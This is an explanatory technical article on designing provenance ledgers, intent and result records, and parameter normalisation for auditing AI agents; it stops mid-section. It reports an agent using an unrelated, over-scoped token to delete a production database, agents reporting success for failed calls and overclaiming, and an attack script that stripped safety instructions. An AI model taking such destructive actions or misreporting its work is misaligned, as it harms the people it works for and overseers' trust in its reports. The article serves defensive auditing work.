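# Provenance ledgers and transactional outboxes for auditing AI agents

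## Tool calls, side effects and what ordinary logs miss

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, choosing actions and reading their results. Its actions can have effects outside the conversation, such as charging a card, changing a database or sending an email. A provenance ledger is an append-only record of what the agent intended, which calls ran, what they returned and what each step depended on. A transactional outbox is an older database technique that keeps a record consistent with the data it describes when a process crashes. Both matter most after an accident, when somebody has to work out what an agent did and ordinary logs often have gaps.

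### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS is a small company whose software runs reservations and payments for car rental firms. The agent deleted the database with a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider.

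In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Crane describes how an agent deleted the company's production database. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It looked for an API token, a secret string that authorises requests to a provider's programming interface, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to delete a storage volume that held the production database and backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway, the provider, asked for no confirmation. Crane writes that nobody at PocketOS knew the token could delete anything, that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that the newest recoverable backup was three months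 old.

Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees about the command but differs about the circumstances. Railway's API carried out the request because the token was valid, as it would have for a deployment script. Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace, or to one project and environment, but this one covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. Abdelwahab also writes that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site. Railway recovered the data. Deletions through the API now wait 48 hours, as deletions through the dashboard already did.

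Crane confirmed the recovery on 27 April, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Until then, PocketOS worked from the three-month-old copy. Crane spent the Saturday after the deletion helping customers rebuild their bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, none of which were stored on the deleted volume. These records did not match the restored database. Stripe still listed and billed newer customers whose PocketOS accounts had disappeared. Crane expected fixing the mismatch to take weeks.

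Crane also asked the agent why it had made the deletion. The agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane presents this as a confession. The agent wrote this account after the deletion, in answer to a question, and how much it can prove depends on how such agents work.

### From a tool call to a side effect

A language model produces text, and an ordinary program called the harness has to act on that text for it to delete a volume or charge a card. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given parameters. In one of Bolin's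 examples, the function is a command shell, the parameters are a command to print a file and the directory to run it in, and the call carries an identifier. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation under the same identifier, and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The loop repeats until the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of tool calls for a single user request.

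A side effect is a change that a tool call makes outside the model, such as a charge, a deleted file or a sent email. Printing a file has no side effect. The model's request has to pass through at least two programs, the harness and the service that receives the call, and either can fail without the other. A request in the conversation therefore doesn't prove that the side effect happened, and it may have happened even if the result is missing.

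Databases have long used transactions to handle partial failure within a single database. A *transaction* is a group of changes that the database applies completely or not at all. The *commit* is the step that makes the group final. If the process crashes before the commit, the database discards the unfinished changes when it restarts. *Durability* is the guarantee that a committed change survives a later crash. Databases usually provide it by writing the change to disk before they confirm the commit.

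An operation is *idempotent* if carrying it out twice leaves the same state as carrying it out once, or in symbols *f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*). Setting an invoice's status to "paid" is idempotent, but charging 120.00 euros is not, because a second charge brings the total to 240.00. Deleting a volume is also idempotent, so an idempotent operation is not necessarily harmless. Idempotence matters because a harness that restarts after a crash often cannot determine whether a step took place, and it can safely repeat the step only if the step is idempotent.

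### A charge, an update and a receipt

Suppose a billing agent has to settle an open invoice. It makes three tool calls to charge the customer 120.00 euros through a payment provider, mark the invoice as paid in the company's own database, and email a receipt. The database's transactional guarantees cover only the second call. Rolling back the transaction would not reverse the charge, and the email cannot be undone once it is sent.

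The harness keeps an ordinary log and adds a line each time a call returns. A crash can then separate the log from the facts at several points:

1. **Before the charge request leaves the harness.** No money has moved and the log is empty. The two agree, but nothing shows that the agent meant to charge anyone.
2. **After the provider takes the money, before its reply arrives.** The customer has paid. The log contains nothing, or at best a timeout.
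3. **After the reply arrives, before the log line reaches the disk.** The harness briefly held proof of the charge and lost it.
4. **After the log line for the charge, before the database commits the update.** The log is right and the database is wrong. A restarted agent that looks only at the invoice will find it open and charge the customer again.
5. **After the commit, before the log line for the update.** The invoice shows as paid, and the log has no entry for the change.
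6. **After the mail server accepts the receipt, before the last log line.** The customer has the receipt, and a harness that resumes from the log will send another.

Writing each log line before the call causes the opposite error, because a crash between the two leaves a line for a charge that never took place. A transactional outbox solves this for the invoice update by putting the log entry and the change into one database transaction. The charge and the email happen outside the database, so they need other methods.

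### Debugging traces, application logs and audit ledgers

Most companies that run agents already collect a lot of data about them, mainly for *observability*, so that engineers can see how a system is behaving and why it is slow or failing. *Auditability* means that someone can establish afterwards what a particular action was without relying on the operator's word. The people who keep records for these two purposes tolerate different flaws in them.

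| | Debugging trace | Application log | Audit ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who relies on it | Developers looking for faults and delays | Engineers who run the service | Auditors, regulators, incident responders |
| May entries go missing? | Yes, by design | Often, through crashes and short retention | No; a failed write has to raise an alarm |
| Can someone alter it? | Usually | Usually, with administrator access | The design has to prevent or expose it |

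A trace records one request's path through a system as a series of timed operations, called spans. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK*, part of a widely used open standard for trace data, describes a batching component that by default queues up to 2,048 finished spans and waits up to five seconds between exports. The component drops any spans that arrive while the queue is full, and a crash between exports loses any still in the queue. Because the component receives only finished spans, a call in progress during the crash leaves no span at all, as with the charge whose reply never arrived.

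Many systems also discard traces on purpose. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* explains that in a busy system a sample of 1% or less can represent the rest very accurately. Such a sample can show how long a typical request takes, but a customer who disputes one charge would have about a 1% chance of finding its trace. Tail sampling, which decides after looking at most or all of a trace, can keep every trace that contains an error, but a wrongful action may not cause an error. The PocketOS deletion was a well-formed request with a valid token, and Railway's API carried it out. OpenTelemetry's guidance is to consider not sampling where regulation forbids dropping data and there is no cheap storage for the unsampled traces.

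The documentation of ApeiroRA, a reference architecture for cloud infrastructure, distinguishes audit logs from ordinary logs by completeness. Audit logs are usually kept for a long time, and the provider must guarantee that every entry arrives. OpenTelemetry lacks this guarantee for audit logs, and ApeiroRA is working with the OpenTelemetry community to add it. Under *Response to Audit Logging Process Failures*, from the US standards institute NIST, a failure of audit logging must trigger an alert. The organisation may also choose to shut the system down, or take a weaker measure such as overwriting the oldest records. Shutting down the billing agent would mean no more charges until the ledger accepts entries again, a step few teams would take if only their debugging traces had failed.

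Records also differ in how well they are protected from alteration. NIST's *Protection of Audit Information* requires organisations to protect audit records and the tools that produce them from unauthorised access, modification and deletion. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability*, from the US government's cloud security programme, includes a control for moving audit logs to a different system from the one that writes them. This separation is useful because an agent with write access to its own record can destroy it in the same accident as the data. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* relates a developer's report that the coding agent Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The deletions included the folders where Git, the version-control system, kept the project's history and logs, so the developer could not restore the files from those folders.

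Even when every system keeps complete logs, engineers may not be able to reliably link the entries for a single action. The engineering blog tianpan.co gives the example of a request to email a quarterly report to a finance chief, which passes through a chat interface, the agent's runtime, the email tool and the mail provider. Each system assigns its own identifier, so engineers have to match entries by user and approximate time. In this example, the runtime's traces expire after 14 days, the chat log after 30 and the tool's log after 90, so from day 15 nobody can recover what the agent decided, although the call itself is still logged. The blog proposes a single record of what the user asked for, what the agent decided and what the tool executed, under an identifier created when the request arrives. That record would be written only when the action completes, so a crash during the action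 could leave no record of it unless the intended call is saved to disk before the harness sends it.

### What an investigator asks

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes audit as the production of evidence. It links this to an old principle of the security researchers Saltzer and Schroeder that a system unable to prevent a compromise should at least record it reliably. After an accident, an investigator needs that evidence to establish what the agent intended, what actually ran, what the call returned, whose authority it was made under, and what else it affected.

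Both accounts of the PocketOS incident reproduce the same delete command, so it is clear what ran, but neither includes the response. A token with access to the whole account technically authorised the command, though Crane and Abdelwahab agree that nobody had told the agent to delete anything. Tallam argues that existing authorisation systems tend to lose this kind of information because they check only one identity, typically the latest caller, in a chain that may run from a person through a planning agent to a second agent and a tool. The deletion's other effects remained unclear for days. Crane at first counted the backups as gone, but Railway later recovered the data.

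Intention is hard to log, and conventional audit records make little provision for it. NIST's *Content of Audit Records* mentions event descriptions, times, addresses, user or process identifiers, success or failure, and file names. It does not mention purpose, perhaps because an investigator can usually ask the person identified in the record. Abdelwahab points out that this fails for agents, because a human who types a command knows the reason for it, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift.

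Asking an agent why it acted differs from interviewing an employee. In the loop that Bolin describes, the question is added to the conversation, and the model generates a new answer from the conversation so far. That conversation may include useful material, such as earlier reasoning that Codex sends back with the history. But when it grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter substitute, and details can disappear. The way the question is asked may also affect the answer. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* notes that agents run on the same obsequious models as consumer chatbots. One would expect such a model to apologize abjectly to an angry owner, whatever had led to the deletion.

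In the PocketOS reply, the agent wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation. A full list of its tool calls would confirm or refute that. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would stay within staging. A list of calls cannot show whether it made that guess, and neither account cites anything from before the deletion that states which environment the agent thought the volume belonged to.

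An agent's explanation also cannot draw on results that the harness never returned to the model. If the billing harness crashes after the provider takes the money but before the reply arrives, the conversation contains a request for a charge and no result. Someone who then asks the agent whether the customer has paid will probably get a fluent answer, but it may be wrong, since agents sometimes report success for calls that failed. The payment provider's records are the place to check whether the 120.00 euros moved.

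## What to record about each decision, call and result

The payment provider's records do not show why the agent made a charge or who had allowed it, so the company needs to record both in its own ledger. One entry per call is not enough, because a call can change several times between the model and the provider.

### Four versions of one charge

Suppose the billing agent looks up the invoice, overlooks that the total already includes 19% VAT, and adds the tax again. It proposes a charge of 142.80 euros. The company forbids charging more than the open balance, so the program that checks tool calls lowers the amount to 120.00. The provider's interface takes amounts in cents, so the harness sends 12000. The provider replies that it has accepted the payment but the customer's bank has not yet confirmed it.

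The proposed action, the authorised action, the dispatched action and the observed result all differ here. A log line such as "charge_card 120.00 OK" matches only the authorised action. An engineer reading it will not notice the VAT mistake, which the agent may repeat in a task where no rule catches it. The line would also look the same if a conversion error had made the harness send 120 instead of 12000, charging the customer 1.20 euros.

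Two ledger entries are enough to distinguish these versions. The harness writes an intent record before it sends the request, and a result record when it receives the reply or stops waiting.

| Record | Field | Value for this charge |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Record number and time | I-417, 09:14:02 |
| | Task | Settle invoice 2291 |
| | Tool | charge_card |
| | Proposed parameters | Customer 881, 142.80 euros |
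| | Policy decision | Lowered to the open balance under charging rules, version 12 |
| | Authorised parameters | Customer 881, 120.00 euros |
| | Authority | Request from the accounts clerk; no approval needed below 500 euros |
| | Request to send | 12000 cents, card on file |
| | Idempotency key | invoice-2291-charge |
| | Depends on | R-416, the result of the invoice lookup |
| Result | Record number and time | R-417, 09:14:03 |
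| | Intent record | I-417 |
| | Outcome | Accepted, awaiting the bank |
| | Provider's reply | Charge number 77, 12000 cents, pending |

The idempotency key is an identifier that lets the provider recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. The authorised parameters should follow one standard form so that two records of the same charge match. An investigator can follow the "depends on" field back to the invoice lookup, find a total marked as including VAT, and conclude that the agent had the right information and misused it.

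If an intent record has no result record, the harness crashed or is still waiting, and somebody has to ask the provider what happened. When the bank confirms the payment, the harness adds a second result record and leaves the first unchanged. Tallam applies the same rule to audit records in general, so nobody edits a finished record, and a correction is a new record that refers to the old one.

### The eight fields of the Agent Flight Recorder

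The billing table covers one simple call by one agent. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a more general scheme with eight fields for every action.

1. **Intent** contains the tool name and arguments that the model proposed, in this case the 142.80 euros. It tells an investigator what the agent was trying to do.
2. **Policy evaluation** lists the rules that checked the proposal, their verdicts (allow, deny or escalate) and the policy version in force. With it, an investigator can determine whether the controls ran and what they decided.
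3. **Human approval** covers who authorised the action, when, and what prompt that person saw. The prompt matters because someone who approved "settle invoice 2291" may never have seen an amount. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to the specific action, instead of a name in a text field.
4. **Execution** is the command or request that actually ran, with its exact parameters.
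5. **Effects** are what changed: the return value, the difference in state, the external response or the error. The field excludes the agent's own interpretation of the outcome.
6. **Context provenance** shows what information the agent acted on and where. It contains the documents retrieved, with a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the content) of each, the earlier tool outputs, and the environment, such as staging or production.
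7. **Code provenance** identifies the software behind the action through hashes of the agent program, its tool wrappers and any add-on packages. After a fault, engineers can use it to find other tasks that ran on the same version.
8. **Delegation provenance** is for work that one agent hands to another. It contains the requesting agent's identity, the matching event in that agent's log and the scope of the authority passed on, so an investigator can establish who asked whom.

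Bindschaedler and colleagues tested whether named fields make logs easier to search. They planted failures in simulated agent logs, then looked for them with text searches and with lookups on the named fields. A text search for policy checks returned 79 entries and one for delegations returned 13, with only one relevant entry in each case. The field lookups returned only the relevant entries. The researchers wrote both the failures and the queries, and they compared their format with plain JSON logs, not with a mature audit system. The test is good evidence that named fields reduce false matches, but we can infer little from it about how much time they would save in a real investigation.

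A Flight Recorder event contains both the proposed action and its effects, so the recorder can complete it only after the call has returned. For a ledger that has to survive crashes, the scheme needs to change so that the harness puts all the information available before the call into the intent record and the effects into the result record.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample audit entry for a coding agent that reads a configuration file, intended as an illustration rather than a finished design. The entry links the call to a session, a step in the agent's plan, and a capability token, which is a permit limited in scope and time. It also records the policy decision, the outcome, and how many times the plan has changed since the user approved it. Labels show whether the input came from a trusted source and which later step receives the output. An investigator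 could use these labels to see whether text from an untrusted web page had reached a payment step.

Chen and colleagues suggest hashing parameters and outputs to limit the personal data in the log, although their example also includes the full file path. A hash lets an investigator confirm a suspected value but not recover an unknown one. The ledger or a separate protected store has to contain the actual amount of a charge.

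Tallam's evidence record is mostly about authority. For an action *a* it is the tuple

*e*(*a*) = ⟨Π, *D*(*a*), *C*, *R*, χ, μ⟩

Π is the full chain of people and agents through which authority passed, including the limits added at each step. *D*(*a*) is the decision, such as allowing the action, modifying it, narrowing the agent's permissions or escalating to a human. *C* is the set of policy clauses behind the decision, χ contains identifiers that connect the record to related ones, and μ is a cryptographic seal. *R* records whether the company's network, identity, endpoint and data controls each carried out the decision. The tuple has no component for the provider's reply, so an auditor with only this record could show that the company had permitted the charge and let it through, but not that any money had moved. A billing ledger would need Tallam's Π and *C* together with the Flight Recorder's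 effects field.

### Storing what each step depended on

A "depends on" field with one record number is enough for a short task. In a longer task, a single decision may depend on a dozen earlier results, and several later steps may depend on that decision, so the ledger has to store these dependencies as a graph.

The usual vocabulary for such graphs is PROV, which the web standards body W3C adopted in April 2013. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) sets out its data model, which has three basic types. An *entity* is a thing such as a document or a piece of data. The metadata organisation Dublin Core summarises an *activity* as something that occurs over a period of time and acts on or with entities. An *agent* is responsible for an activity or for an entity's existence. The word is broader here than elsewhere in AI, since a PROV agent can be a person, such as the accounts clerk, or a program,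 such as the billing agent.

A database can store the graph as a table with one row per link. For the charge, some of the rows would be:

| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Model run 12 | used | Prompt that includes lookup result R-416 |
| Proposed charge of 142.80 euros | wasGeneratedBy | Model run 12 |
| Charge call I-417 | wasInformedBy | Model run 12 |
| Provider's reply R-417 | wasGeneratedBy | Charge call I-417 |
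| Charge call I-417 | wasAssociatedWith | Billing agent |
| Billing agent | actedOnBehalfOf | Accounts clerk |

Most of these links point from a result back to its origin. An investigator can follow them from the provider's reply to the charge call, the model run and the prompt. Responders looking for damage follow them in the opposite direction, from a bad input to everything that may have come from it.

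PROV has no types for prompts or model runs. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. In this extension, an AI agent is a kind of PROV agent, and each tool execution and each model run is an activity. A model run uses a prompt and a particular model, with its provider and settings, and generates a response that the graph attributes to the agent. A tool execution can be informed by one or more model runs. Because these are subtypes of the PROV types, a single query can trace the agent's steps and the ordinary software steps before and after them.

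Souza and colleagues' open-source implementation captures most of this automatically. A developer adds one line above a tool's code, and the software saves the tool's inputs and outputs each time it runs. A wrapper around the model saves each prompt, response and model setting. They applied it to a metal 3D printing process at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent chooses the print settings for each layer, taking its earlier decisions into account. One bad decision can therefore spoil many later layers, and the graph lets a researcher trace a faulty layer back to the prompt and sensor data behind it. They demonstrated the system but reported no error rates, and the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development.

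A harness can record which prompt a model run used, but it cannot easily determine which part of the prompt mattered. By the time the billing agent emails the receipt, the prompt may contain every result since the task began, so the graph links the email to all of them. For this reason, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, separates influence from support. A tool output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action but cannot support it. The survey proposes marking a link as a candidate when information could have flowed but nobody has established support. The harness can sometimes find stronger evidence for a link by matching values, for example when the customer number in the charge is identical to the one in the lookup result. This works for numbers and names, but not for an instruction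 that the model has paraphrased.

### How far a shared format exists

Agent ledgers have no common standard yet. Wang and colleagues list a unified trace format among the field's open problems, and Chen and colleagues name a provenance format as a candidate for standardisation. Chen and colleagues also found that none of the ten agent security benchmarks they reviewed evaluates whether an audit format is complete.

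Several proposals have been submitted as drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may submit a draft, and drafts expire unless renewed. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for session details and message exchanges. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a JSON record with mandatory fields for the agent's identity, the class of action, the outcome and a trust level. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) argues that an audit has to link intent, delegation, authorisation and execution, which existing mechanisms often record as isolated events. The three drafts overlap, but the first starts from a conversation, the second from an action and the third from a chain of delegation.

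OpenTelemetry, the open standard for trace data, is closer to everyday use. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines common names for agent steps and tool calls, but these conventions still had "Development" status in spring 2026. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reported that the project had made no official release of its generative AI conventions by 21 August. Under *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, recording the messages to and from the model, including tool arguments and results, is opt-in. With the default settings, a company's trace may therefore show that the billing agent called the model but omit the amount and the customer.

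A team building a ledger today has to choose its own fields. It can make a later move to another format easier by giving every record a format version, using PROV's names for the links, and storing the OpenTelemetry trace identifier next to its own.

### Whether to record the model's written reasoning

Many models write out some reasoning before a tool call. Designers of audit systems disagree about whether a harness that receives this text should save it with the intent record.

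Yu (2026) argues in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* that an audit trail must show why an agent decided to act as well as what it did, and includes the reasoning chain among the things to record. In the PocketOS case, reasoning saved at the time might have shown which environment the agent thought the volume belonged to and any safer options it had considered and rejected. However, Yu's sample code does not show how to store this reasoning. It writes entries before a call and after an error, and they contain little more than the time, session, function name and error details.

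Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of the Flight Recorder and store only the proposed action. They leave it out because reasoning text varies between providers and model versions, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid logging it.

These reasons are not equally strong. A contractual ban is decisive for the company that signed the contract. Instability is a good reason not to build automatic checks on the text, since a model update could break them, but an investigator can still read old passages after an update. Privacy is a serious concern because reasoning may repeat anything in the conversation, including details of customers unrelated to the invoice. But tool parameters and replies can also contain personal data, and the Flight Recorder keeps both in a separate encrypted store. The same approach would work for reasoning,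 perhaps with a shorter retention period.

It is harder to tell whether the text gives the real cause of an action. The billing agent might add VAT because an old email in its prompt mentioned a net price, but write only that it is applying the standard rate. That would describe the calculation accurately but omit the email's influence. An investigator who relied on it would correct the tax instructions and leave the misleading email in place.

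*K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2023 and 2025 for the view that a model's account of its own reasoning is unreliable. It also reports results from its own benchmark, in which three AI judges scored the work of nine leading models on real scientific requests. The most common failure was overclaiming, which appeared in 31.4% of assessments. This figure concerns claims in finished work, so it is only indirect evidence about the reasoning before a tool call, but it is a reason not to treat anything an agent writes about its own work as proof.

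Their research assistant keeps two records for this reason. The agent writes a notebook of its hypotheses, methods and decisions. The application keeps a separate log by observing the agent's actions and fingerprinting the files they touch, and the agent has no tool for writing to that log. The software can compare the two records and mark each file cited in the notebook as current, stale or unverified. Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction when they classify records by how they were produced.

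This arrangement also suits a billing ledger. Where the contract allows, the harness can save the reasoning in a protected store, label it as the agent's own account and put only a reference in the intent record. Investigators can use the reasoning to find leads, then check them against the observed calls. A short statement of purpose takes fewer resources and is often more useful. Chen and colleagues' sample entry, for example, includes a description of the plan step that explains why the agent is reading the file. If the harness also required the agent to name the environment it expected to change, such as "staging", the harness could check that name against the provider's data before sending a delete request.

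### A minimal and a full record

A small team may not be able to fill every field at once. The minimal version below still has separate intent and result records, because without them a crash can erase all trace of a call.

| Subject | Minimal record | The full record adds | Lost without the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and order | Record number, task, time, format version | Parent records in other agents' ledgers, trace identifier | The path of a task across several agents |
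| Action | Tool, authorised parameters, idempotency key | Proposed parameters, exact request | Whether the model, the policy check or the harness introduced an error |
| Authority | Agent and credential used | Person who made the request, chain of delegation, policy version and verdict, approver and prompt shown | Whether anyone had allowed the action, or the credential merely made it possible |
| Result | Outcome, including "unknown", and the provider's reference number | Full reply, state before and after | What to restore, if the provider no longer has the details |
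| Dependencies | None beyond the order of records in a task | Links to the prompts, documents, memory items and results used | Which later actions a bad input could have reached |
| Software | Model name | Model settings, versions of the instructions, harness and tools | Which other tasks ran with the same fault |
| Agent's account | None | Stated purpose, expected environment, reference to saved reasoning | What the agent appeared to believe before it acted |

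The structured fields take little space. In the Flight Recorder tests, a simulated event grew from 272 bytes in plain JSON to 476 bytes in the eight-field format, so 100,000 events would take less than 50 megabytes. Full prompts and replies can be far larger, and they contain most of the sensitive data.

With the minimal record, the company can still show that the agent charged 120.00 euros to customer 881 and look up the payment with the provider. It cannot discover that the agent first asked for 142.80 euros. The missing dependency links matter more in longer tasks. Without them, an investigator who learns that the invoice lookup returned another customer's data has to treat every later action in the task as suspect, and has no record of whether the agent carried the data into other tasks through its memory.

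## Putting tool parameters into a standard form

Two records of the same charge match only if the harness writes the parameters the same way each time. A language model may write them differently from one call to the next. For example, the billing agent could write the amount as 120 in one call and 120.00 in the next, or list the customer and currency in a different order.

*Syntactic normalisation* gives equal requests identical bytes, so that a program can compare them by their hashes. *Semantic normalisation* establishes what a request will act on, such as which invoice "latest" refers to. A ledger needs both. Two requests to delete "staging" can match byte for byte and still delete different volumes if an engineer has moved the name to another volume between them. The harness therefore resolves the meaning before it produces the final bytes.

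### Identical bytes for equal requests

Tool calls usually arrive as JSON, a text format made of named values. JSON allows many spellings of the same data, and each spelling has its own hash. Here are two spellings of the 120.00 euro charge:

| | Text | Checksum |
|---|---|---|
| First spelling | `{"amount":120.00,"currency":"EUR","customer":881}` | 7c110f2e |
| Second spelling | `{"customer":881,"amount":120.0,"currency":"EUR"}` | 7b060efe |
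| Both, after normalisation | `{"amount":120,"currency":"EUR","customer":881}` | 5c460ea0 |

The checksum is Adler-32, which is simple enough to work out by hand. A real ledger needs a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, because anyone can easily construct two texts with the same Adler-32 value.

The last row follows the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), which Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman define in *RFC 8785*. JCS removes the spaces between elements and sorts the names in every object, including nested ones. It keeps lists in their original order, which can matter. It writes numbers as JavaScript does, so 120.00, 120.0 and 1.2e2 all become 120. It encodes the text as UTF-8.

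JCS treats every number as a double-precision floating-point value, which cannot represent all long integers exactly. The account numbers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 both become 9007199254740992, so charges to two different customers could have the same hash. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as strings, and they also expect applications to avoid floating-point for money because of rounding. But JCS never changes the contents of a string, so "120.00" and "120.0" in quotation marks would again have different hashes. The billing harness can avoid both rounding and inconsistent hashes by storing the currency and the amount as a whole number of cents, 12000.

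The main alternative is CBOR, a binary format for much the same kinds of data. The RFC Editor's *RFC 8949* (2020) defines it and includes optional rules for deterministic encoding, which always use the shortest form of a value. The two schemes differ in several ways that affect a ledger:

| | JCS | Deterministic CBOR |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Readable text | Binary data |
| Order of names | Alphabetical by character code, so "aa" comes before "z" | By encoded bytes, which start with the length, so "z" comes before "aa" |
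| 120 and 120.0 | Both become `120` | `18 78` and `f9 57 80`, unless the application adds a rule |
| Long integers | Exact up to about 9 × 10¹⁵ | Exact |
| Repeated names | Forbidden | Invalid, but decoders handle them differently |
| Unicode variants | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Repeated field names are a security problem. If a request contains two "amount" fields, the program that checks company policy may read the first, 120, while the payment tool reads the second, 1,200. The harness should reject such a request before normalising its parameters.

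Unicode can encode the "ü" in "Müller" as one character or as a "u" followed by a combining mark. The two forms look the same on screen but have different hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues chose deterministic CBOR for the Agent Flight Recorder partly to remove this variation, but the rules in RFC 8949 do not remove it because they compare text byte by byte. *dCBOR* (McNally, 2025) proposes a stricter profile that does. It accepts only one Unicode form, NFC, encodes 2 and 2.0 identically, and requires decoders to reject data that breaks its rules. The profile was still an individual draft in February 2026. The IETF's CBOR working group has a separate draft, Lundblade's *CBOR Serialization and Determinism* (2026).

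For a billing harness, JCS is probably the better choice, since the calls are already in JSON and engineers can read the stored form. *AEX* (2026), a protocol for signed records of language model responses, also uses JCS. It puts a tag such as "AEX-REQ-V1" in front of the normalised text before hashing, so that nobody can pass off the hash of a request as the hash of a response. CBOR is better when parameters contain binary data or very long integers.

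### What the request will act on

An agent often writes parameters that only make sense in context. Semantic normalisation replaces them with values that an investigator can still interpret a year later.

| Type of parameter | What the agent wrote | Standard form |
|---|---|---|
| Missing default | No payment method | Card on file, charged immediately |
| Relative path | `../receipts/2291.pdf` | `/srv/billing/receipts/2291.pdf` on a named machine |
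| Moving alias | "latest" invoice | Invoice 2291 |
| Environment | "staging" | The provider's project and environment identifiers |
| Currency unit | 120.00 euros | 12000 cents, EUR |
| Local time | End of 30 June 2026 in Berlin | 2026-06-30T22:00:00Z, Europe/Berlin |
| Account | "our payment account" | The account's identifier at the provider |

A service can change its defaults without notice, so the harness should send the filled-in values as well as record them. Otherwise the ledger might show an immediate charge while the provider only reserves the money. The harness also needs a table of currency units. Multiplying every amount by 100 correctly converts euros to cents, but it would overcharge customers paying in yen a hundredfold, because the yen has no smaller unit in use. For future events, the ledger should keep the time zone as well as the UTC time, because governments sometimes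 change their clock rules.

To put a path into standard form, the harness has to join two pieces of text and then follow any symbolic links to find the file that the tool will change. A folder in the path may be a symbolic link, which points to a different folder.

The account, environment and resource identifiers matter most in an accident. In the PocketOS incident, looking up the volume with the provider before deleting it could have exposed the agent's mistake about the environment.

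Such lookups complicate the design because their answers change over time. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes an authorisation layer that puts each proposed action into a standard form before checking it against policy. The conversion is a pure function, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, and the policy check makes no network requests. A harness can preserve this property by making all its lookups first, saving each answer with the time, and passing the saved answers to the pure function. An investigator can then repeat the calculation later without asking the provider what "latest" referred to at the time. The conversion is also fast; Fatmi measured a median of 0.42 milliseconds on a developer workstation.

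*Provable Authority* (2026) requires the standard form of a payment to include at least the amount and currency, the payer, the source and destination of the money, the fees, a hash of the invoice or purpose, and the period in which the payment is valid. Its protocol also requires fixed rules for timestamps, Unicode and empty values. Any material change to the payment requires a new hash, a new policy decision and, where applicable, a new approval.

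### AIRGuard's four-part record

The same action can have different names in different agent frameworks. One may call the payment tool `charge_card` and another `create_payment`, so a policy rule or ledger search for the first name would miss the second. Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *AIRGuard*, deal with this by converting every tool call into four parts:

*ā* = (κ, *y*, *e*, *s*)

| Part | Meaning | For the billing charge |
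|---|---|---|
| κ, capability class | A label from a fixed list of action types | Charge a payment card |
| *y*, target | The specific object or resource acted on | Customer 881's card on file, in the live account |
| *e*, expected effect | The change that would be visible from outside | 120.00 euros move from the customer to the company |
| *s*, influencing resource | The item that most directly led the agent to propose the action | Invoice lookup R-416 |

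AIRGuard checks each action before it runs. It compares the action's capability and target with what the user's task permits, and decides how far to trust a suggestion based on the resource it came from. For instance, a web page may supply an email recipient, but it cannot authorise the email. AIRGuard also records each normalised action in a running ledger, together with the authority, risk level, decision and observed effect, so it can detect sequences such as reading a secret and then sending data over the network.

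AIRGuard reduced the success rate of attacks on agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 36.3% to 5.5% on AgentTrap, a set of 91 attacks and 50 harmless tasks. Completion of the harmless tasks fell from 88% to 84%. On a second benchmark, DTAP-150, completion fell from 90% to 72%. These figures are for the whole guard, so they are only indirect evidence for the four-part record.

The capability and target are usually easy to fill in. The expected effect is easy for a payment tool, because it follows from the parameters, but much harder for a command shell. In one AgentTrap case, the agent had to run a script called `package_skill.py`, whose name suggests that it only packages files. When the agent ran it under a competing defence, the script also removed the safety sections from the project's instruction file. The command's parameters would not have revealed this. AIRGuard can inspect a script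 before running it, but its prediction may still be wrong, so the intent record should label the expected effect as a prediction.

The influencing resource field is also partly a guess, since a harness can rarely determine which part of a prompt mattered. The benchmarks measured blocked attacks and completed tasks, not whether AIRGuard identified the right document, so a ledger should use this field in addition to its full dependency links.

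### How normalisation can damage the record

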